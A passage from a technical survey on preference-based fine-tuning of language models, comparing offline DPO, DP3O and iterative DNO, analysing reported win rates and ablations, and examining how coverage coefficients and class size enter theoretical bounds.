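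*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) proposes a different cause. Iterative DPO usually begins by fitting a separate preference model to the original pairs. In each round, that model picks the best and worst of several new responses, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Offline DPO has no separate model, because the policy itself represents the preferences through its log-ratios. The paper calls the separate model *explicit* and the one represented by the policy *implicit*.

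The controlled experiment uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A larger "golden" reward model relabels the pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model and also evaluates the final policies, so the true preferences are known. The explicit model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and trains on the same pairs, so the iterative method receives no extra information about preferences, but it still performs better.

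The explicit model predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit one and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. (The printed definition of the implicit probabilities leaves out $\beta$. If the evaluation did too, the comparison of probabilities was unfair to the implicit model, but the ranking test isn't affected.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the two model classes. On top of the shared network, the explicit model adds one weight for each of $d$ features, while the implicit one uses the language model's output layer, with $d$ weights for each word in the vocabulary. When they flipped labels at random, only the implicit model could memorize them. The explicit model's smaller class corresponds to a smaller $\log|\Pi|$ in the theorems.

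Their method, DP3O, trains offline on the original pairs but replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and the explicit model's probability. It therefore uses the same responses as DPO, with different labels. The table shows the larger model's average win rate against the starting model and the preferred responses in the dataset. The last two columns come from runs in which Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% or 45% of the labels.

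| Method | Responses | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | Original | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | New | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

DP3O's better labels close about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, leaving nearly five points. Measured by the gain in true reward (1.22 for DPO, 1.39 for DP3O and 1.71 for iterative DPO), they close about a third. New responses are the most likely explanation for the rest of the gap. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO and note that it trains in 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. The benefit of DP3O also looks smaller in larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, it beats DPO by 2.5 length-controlled points with Mistral-7B and by 1.1 with Llama-3-8B. Without the length control, DPO is slightly ahead on Llama.

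Sampling new responses can make the policy worse when many labels are wrong. Flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels multiplies every preference's distance from one half by $1-2\epsilon$. At 30% this factor is 0.4, so the learner needs about 6 times as many pairs for the same precision, and at 45% it needs about 100 times as many. The explicit model then learns little, and iterative DPO trains on its mistakes. With 45% flipped, the average win rate drops from 19% to 13% to 11% over the three rounds. The coverage improvement theorem of Kim and colleagues assumes that the labels follow the true preferences, and when they don't, better coverage only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

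The summarization experiments of Kim and colleagues provide the opposite control, because both learners use labels from the same explicit reward model. The on-policy learner still performs better, so an explicit model isn't the whole explanation either. How much of the remaining advantage comes from coverage is uncertain, because the number of pairs was unequal. On a fixed set of responses, soft labels performed better than hard ones for Zhang and colleagues, but 4.8 points worse in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment. The designs differ in several ways that could matter. Zhang and colleagues keep some weight on the observed winner, whereas Kim and colleagues use a ready-made reward model and multiply its score differences by 100 before converting them to probabilities.

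The two explanations are separate if coverage means a density ratio, because swapping the preference model leaves every ratio unchanged. But the coefficients of Rosset and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues also depend on the model class, and a class that generalizes better from old responses to new ones has a smaller coefficient on the same data. The explicit model's accuracy on newly generated responses may be an example of this. If so, part of what Zhang and colleagues found is an effect of coverage as the theorems define it.

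### From win rates to distances

Most of these experiments confirm or contradict an ordering: squared loss above logistic loss, χPO above DPO at small $\beta$, or fresh pairs above old ones. This is a modest test, because many theories would predict the same ordering. None of the comparisons above checks the $1/N$ rate, which would require varying only the number of pairs and seeing whether the distance to the target halves when $N$ quadruples. With known rewards and a short list of allowed answers per prompt, an experimenter could compute the target exactly and measure that distance.

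Two policies' win rates against the same baseline can't differ by more than the average total variation distance between the policies. DPO at $\beta=0.05$ won 55.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 38.0% after four, with the same target in both cases. If these averages are exact, the two policies are at least 0.178 apart, so at least one of them is 0.089 or more from the target. However, a high win rate is no evidence that a policy is close to its target.

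The experiments mostly do not measure the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the boundedness and curvature constants in their bound but not the coverage constant. Huang and colleagues came closest when they measured the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference model. By Jensen's inequality, the average density ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 10 would mean a coefficient of at least 22,000. But this bounds the learned policy's coefficient, while the χPO guarantee depends on the coefficient of the comparison policy.

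## Full training runs compared with the theorem

Full DNO runs train a chat model for several rounds and measure how often its responses beat a strong opponent's. The published runs show large gains, but they use a practical variant, DNO-Prct, for which several steps of the proof do not hold. The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything at the size of a real language model.

### One round of the practical algorithm

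Rosset and colleagues split their prompts into parts and use a new part in each round. A round has six steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes five responses to each prompt. It samples at temperature 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and with top-p 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each position.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, writes one more response.
3. The teacher rates all six responses side by side in one query, on a scale from 0 to 6.
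4. The trainer pairs winners with losers. A winner must score 5 or 6 and beat the loser by at least two points, or by one point if the policy wrote the winner.
5. The trainer adds up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs, up to 15% of those from the round before, and so on, without new ratings.
6. The policy trains on all these pairs with the DPO loss, for at most one pass, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy.

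After the last round, the trainer keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

### Reported win rates

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for six rounds on about 600,000 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4%, and its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses, rose from 10.8% to 33.1%. They summarize this as a rise from 7% to 33%, which compares the initial raw rate with the final length-controlled rate.

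Tsai and colleagues published their re-implementation in November 2026, although the runs date from 2024. They trained two models for three rounds on the 63,967 prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset, with GPT-4o as the teacher. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length, start to end (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
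| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 2,237 to 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 1,375 to 7,506 |

GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from the students' responses merely resembling GPT-4o's. As a partial test, Tsai and colleagues had larger open-weight models from the students' own families do the rating. The Llama student kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral student 82%. GPT-4o was still the judge, and they did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in those runs.

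Each result comes from a single run, and the ratings do not control for length. Mistral's responses became more than five times as long, and nobody has checked whether the length adjustment works for responses that long.

Neither paper reports the new policy's win rate against its predecessor, which is the comparison the theory is about. The closest evidence is the average rating of the Llama model's own samples, which was 3.28 at the start of the first round, 4.43 at the second and 4.52 at the third. These averages are only roughly comparable, because each round used different prompts and rated the responses relative to one another. A direct test with 1,000 comparisons would measure the win rate against the predecessor to within about 4 points, and would add little to the roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o that the full pipeline already makes.

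### What the ablations can tell

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure from the Llama runs. The win rates below are against GPT-4o:

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
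| No reuse of earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowers the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 9 points, but three of the four shift the raw win rate by less than a point. Since the full procedure also gives the longest responses, its advantage depends largely on the length adjustment. The evidence is strongest for reusing earlier pairs. The variant without reuse started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 length-controlled points and 3.5 raw points lower than a matching run that reused pairs.

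Differences of this size can also have other causes. The full procedure scored 45.3% in the main run and 43.9% in the ablation setup. A third set of scripts, which allowed at most 2,000 training steps per round, gave 37.7% with the same rating margin.

Two other sweeps changed the number of pairs. Sampling five responses per prompt instead of one raised the number of pairs from 6,733 to 68,524, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 44.9% to 43.9%. Raising the required rating margin from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and the win rate rose from 36.6% to 38.1%. If the distance to the target scaled as $1/\sqrt N$ and nothing else changed, the distance would have fallen to a third in the first sweep and grown ninefold in the second.

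This doesn't refute the theorem, because the mix of pairs changed along with their number, and the runs measured a win rate rather than a distance. But it suggests that something other than sampling error limits these runs. The 1,815 pairs fill only about 57 batches of 32, and the model still gained 6 points over its starting score. The theorem requires a policy that minimizes the loss, and training probably didn't reach one in so few steps.

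In a related 2024 check, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds of their smaller run, shuffled them and trained the initial model on them in one pass. The raw win rate was 18.3%, compared with 25.0% for training in rounds. Both runs used the same responses, so the dataset's coverage can't explain the difference. The runs differed in the order of the pairs and the reference policy.

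### Where the proof breaks

| Practical choice | Step of the proof that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Ratings replace win rates | The target fits every label exactly, or at least on average |
| Every winner gets a label of 1 | The target minimizes the expected loss |
| Only wide-margin pairs count | The $N$ pairs are independent draws from $\rho$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ |
| Old pairs return in later rounds | The identity $h_{\pi^*}=\Delta$, and the independence of the data from $\pi_t$ |
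| The sampler drops unlikely tokens | The change of measure, if a density ratio bounds $C$ |
| The trainer keeps one checkpoint | None in the one-round theorem, but the convergence argument over many rounds |

Rosset and colleagues describe the reward of a response as its win rate against the other five candidates. For each of the policy's own responses, one of those five is the teacher's response. Suppose a policy response wins half its comparisons with the policy's other samples and 15% of those with the teacher's response. Its estimated win rate averages 0.43, although its true win rate against $\pi_t$ is 0.50. The teacher's response is compared only with the policy's samples, so its estimate has no such bias. At $\eta=0.1$, an error of 0.07 doubles the probability of the teacher's response relative to the policy's.

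Rating with scores also removes cycles within a query, because each response gets one number and comparing those numbers always gives a consistent ranking. The cyclic preferences that motivated DNO can appear only as scores that change from one query to the next. Tsai and colleagues did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

**Hard labels.** With exact labels at $\eta=0.1$, the log-ratios of two responses never need to differ by more than 10, but hard labels widen the gap until training stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the stopping point as the moment when the slope of a pair's loss falls below a tolerance $\tau$. This gives a final gap of

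$$\frac1\beta\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the log-ratios in DPO. Kruzhilov's runs with a 4-billion-parameter model suggest a $\tau$ of about 0.0006. At $\beta=0.1$, the value that Tsai and colleagues used, the formula then gives a gap of 51, about the largest gap that an exact update would call for at $\eta=0.02$. The tolerance depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so this is only an order of magnitude.

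Selecting only pairs with a wide rating margin also makes the labels look more certain than they are. Suppose one response is truly better by one point and each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The better response then gets the higher rating 76% of the time. Among pairs whose ratings differ by at least two points, it does so 93% of the time, even though the true difference is still one point.

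The filter also changes how many pairs each prompt contributes. A prompt with no candidate scoring at least 5 contributes none, while a prompt with three good and three bad responses contributes nine overlapping pairs. The proof still holds if $C$ is defined for the selected pairs, but the new coefficient may be larger because the data no longer include comparisons such as a response rated 3 against one rated 1.

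**Reused pairs.** A label reused from an earlier round reflects a comparison with an earlier policy, so it can be wrong for the current round when preferences are cyclic. But reuse may improve coverage. Once training has suppressed a bad behavior, new samples rarely show it, so new pairs alone would do little to prevent its return. Rosset and colleagues added reuse to keep suppressed behaviors from coming back.

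Truncated sampling makes the policy that generates the data differ from $\pi_t$. If top-p sampling removes an average of 1% of the probability at each token, a 300-token response drawn from the full policy has about a 5% chance of containing only tokens the sampler allows. The sampler could never produce the other 95% of such responses, so the largest density ratio is infinite. The coefficient based on squared errors can still be finite if the model generalizes from the responses in the data.

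The convergence guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies, not to the best checkpoint alone. Validation gives a different guarantee for that checkpoint. With 805 held-out prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured win rates of six checkpoints simultaneously within 5.8 percentage points of their true values, with 95% confidence. This holds regardless of coverage and the size of the policy class, but it doesn't bound the distance to the target.

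### Realistic magnitudes in the bound

Even a run that followed the idealized algorithm exactly would have problematically large likelihood ratios. If one round makes every token of a 300-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes $1.1^{300}$ (about 2.6 trillion) times as likely, and its log-ratio is 28.6.

The policy class is also very large. It contains all settings of a 7-billion-parameter model, so $\log|\Pi|\approx 7.8\times10^{10}$, and the earlier worked example required about $2\times10^{15}$ pairs, or 30 billion for every prompt in UltraFeedback. Setting $R_{\max}$ to 28.6 and $C$ to the density ratio of 2.6 trillion raises the requirement to about $1.7\times10^{28}$ pairs.

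A 10% change per token is smaller than the change Kruzhilov measured after DPO training. It corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.095 per token, while the measured KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$. Over 300 tokens, the measured values add up to average log-ratios of about 160 and 250. Kruzhilov's runs used a much smaller $\beta$ than the DNO runs, so they may have moved the policy further.

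Neither DNO paper reports log-ratios, but the response lengths in the smaller run of Rosset and colleagues show that the first round was a large step. Sampled responses averaged 162 words before it, with a standard deviation of 190, and 671 words after it, with a standard deviation of 546. If two distributions have means that differ by $a$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, their total variation distance is at least

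$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(s_1+s_2)^2}.$$

Here that value is 0.32, assuming the two rounds use similar prompts. This casts doubt, at least for the first round, on the expectation that $C$ stays moderate because fine-tuning changes the model little.

### Why the worst case overstates the difficulty

A large density ratio need not mean a large concentrability coefficient. Consider responses of 300 tokens, each of which is either A or B. The current policy chooses each token by a fair coin flip, the target chooses A 55% of the time, and the learned policy chooses A 56% of the time. The response that consists entirely of A's is 2.6 trillion times as likely under the target as under the current policy. But the target gives this response with a probability of only $10^{-78}$. If both responses in every pair come from the current policy, then:

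| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of the target | 2.6 trillion |
| Average density ratio of the target | 20 |
| DNO coefficient $C$ | 1.05 |

The coefficient is near 1 because the learned policy makes the same small error at every token, and that error is visible in ordinary samples. The boundedness assumption is also misleading here, because $R_{\max}$ has to be at least 38 to cover every possible response, even though about 95% of the target's responses have log-ratios between $-2$ and 5.

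The example is favorable because real tokens depend on one another, and a model can be wrong about one phrase without being wrong elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also note that their coverage coefficient may grow only polynomially with the distance $r$ from the target, well below its general upper bound of $e^{2r}$.

Counting every parameter setting overstates $\log|\Pi|$ as well. Tsai and colleagues trained *low-rank adapters*, which leave the original weights fixed and add a small trainable update. If rank-16 adapters change only the query and value matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they have about 6.8 million parameters. This reduces the number of pairs required from $2\times10^{15}$ to about $2\times10^{12}$, still far too many to collect. With one pair for each UltraFeedback prompt, $C=10$ and $R_{\max}=5$, the bound on the squared distance drops below 1 only if about 365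 bits, the size of 23 16-bit numbers, are enough to describe each policy in the class.

Such extreme compression is possible in some settings. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study training on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first train a strong teacher and then transfer what it learned to a student whose update may have as few as one trainable number. Their bound replaces the size of the class with the number of bits $b$ in the compressed update. With $m$ training prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, the expected reward is at least the measured reward minus approximately

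$$\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+2\log b+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. An update of 100 bits and 10,000 prompts give a deduction of 0.064 at 95% confidence. Across four domains, the guarantees of Zhu and colleagues came within 6–11% of the trained models' accuracy and exceeded the base models' by 9–51%. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance.

These bounds have no concentrability coefficient because the checker can score the learned policy's own answers. They apply to reward rather than distance to a target. The DNO runs did not compress their updates this way, so the result does not guarantee anything about DNO, but it is evidence that parameter counts are the wrong measure.

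### What a practitioner can measure

Log-ratios are the easiest quantity to check. The trainer should compute them on held-out pairs and on fresh samples from the learned policy. Their average on the fresh samples estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_t)$, and their upper tail shows how many of the learned policy's responses were rare under $\pi_t$.

Neither the training loss nor the value of $\beta$ is a reliable guide to KL. Because the DPO loss depends on $\beta$ times the gap between log-ratios, runs can have nearly identical loss curves but different KL, and Kruzhilov found several-fold differences between such runs. In theory a smaller $\beta$ moves the target further from the reference policy, but at $\beta=0.0005$ the gradients were so weak that the model barely moved.

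As rules of thumb, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests treating an estimated coverage coefficient below 30 as reasonable, using caution between 30 and 100, and not deploying the policy above 100. The result depends heavily on which coefficient one estimates. In the two-token example, the average density ratio of 20 is in the reasonable range, but the largest ratio, 2.6 trillion, is far above the limit for deployment.

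A second check is to compute the regression error, $(h_{\hat\pi}-\Delta)^2$, separately on new samples from $\pi_t$, samples from $\hat\pi$, teacher responses and reused pairs. If it is ten times as large on samples from $\hat\pi$ as on samples from $\pi_t$, poor coverage is a likely cause. The true $\Delta$ is unknown, but the trainer can estimate it twice, using separate sets of opponents, and multiply the two residuals. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so they cancel on average. With 1,000 pairs and 20 comparisons per response, or 40,000 comparisons in total, the mean product has a standard error of about 0.0016. At $\eta=0.1$, that is accurate enough to detect an average $D^2$ of 1, which corresponds to a squared reward error of 0.01.

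The samples from $\hat\pi$ matter most. Let $\delta(x,y)=r(x,y)-\eta\log\big(\hat\pi(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x)\big)$ be the part of the reward that the policy has not fitted. For each prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[e^{\delta/\eta}\big]-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\delta]}{\eta}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\hat\pi}(\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

*PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses the same approximation for a policy built by combining others. It notes that the variance should be measured on responses the combined policy generates, and that a fixed calibration set gives the right answer only if its responses are similar to those. For DNO with $\eta=0.1$, a residual standard deviation of 0.03 implies a KL divergence of about 0.045 and a distance of at most about 0.15.

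*The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that KL and the paper's finer-grained measure of coverage are impossible to estimate in general, because both depend on the unknown density of the data distribution. By contrast, known win rates would determine the density of the DNO target up to the constant $Z(x)$. But the exact values of $C$ and $R_{\max}$ can depend on responses that a sample misses, so a sample may not be enough to compute them.

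Suppose the learned policy fits every reward perfectly except for one response, which it gives once in 1,000 tries and undervalues by 0.9. At $\eta=0.1$, the variance formula estimates a KL divergence of 0.04, but the true value is 2.2, and the target policy gives that response 89% of the time. A sample of 500 responses from the learned policy has a 61% chance of not including that response, in which case the measured error would be zero.
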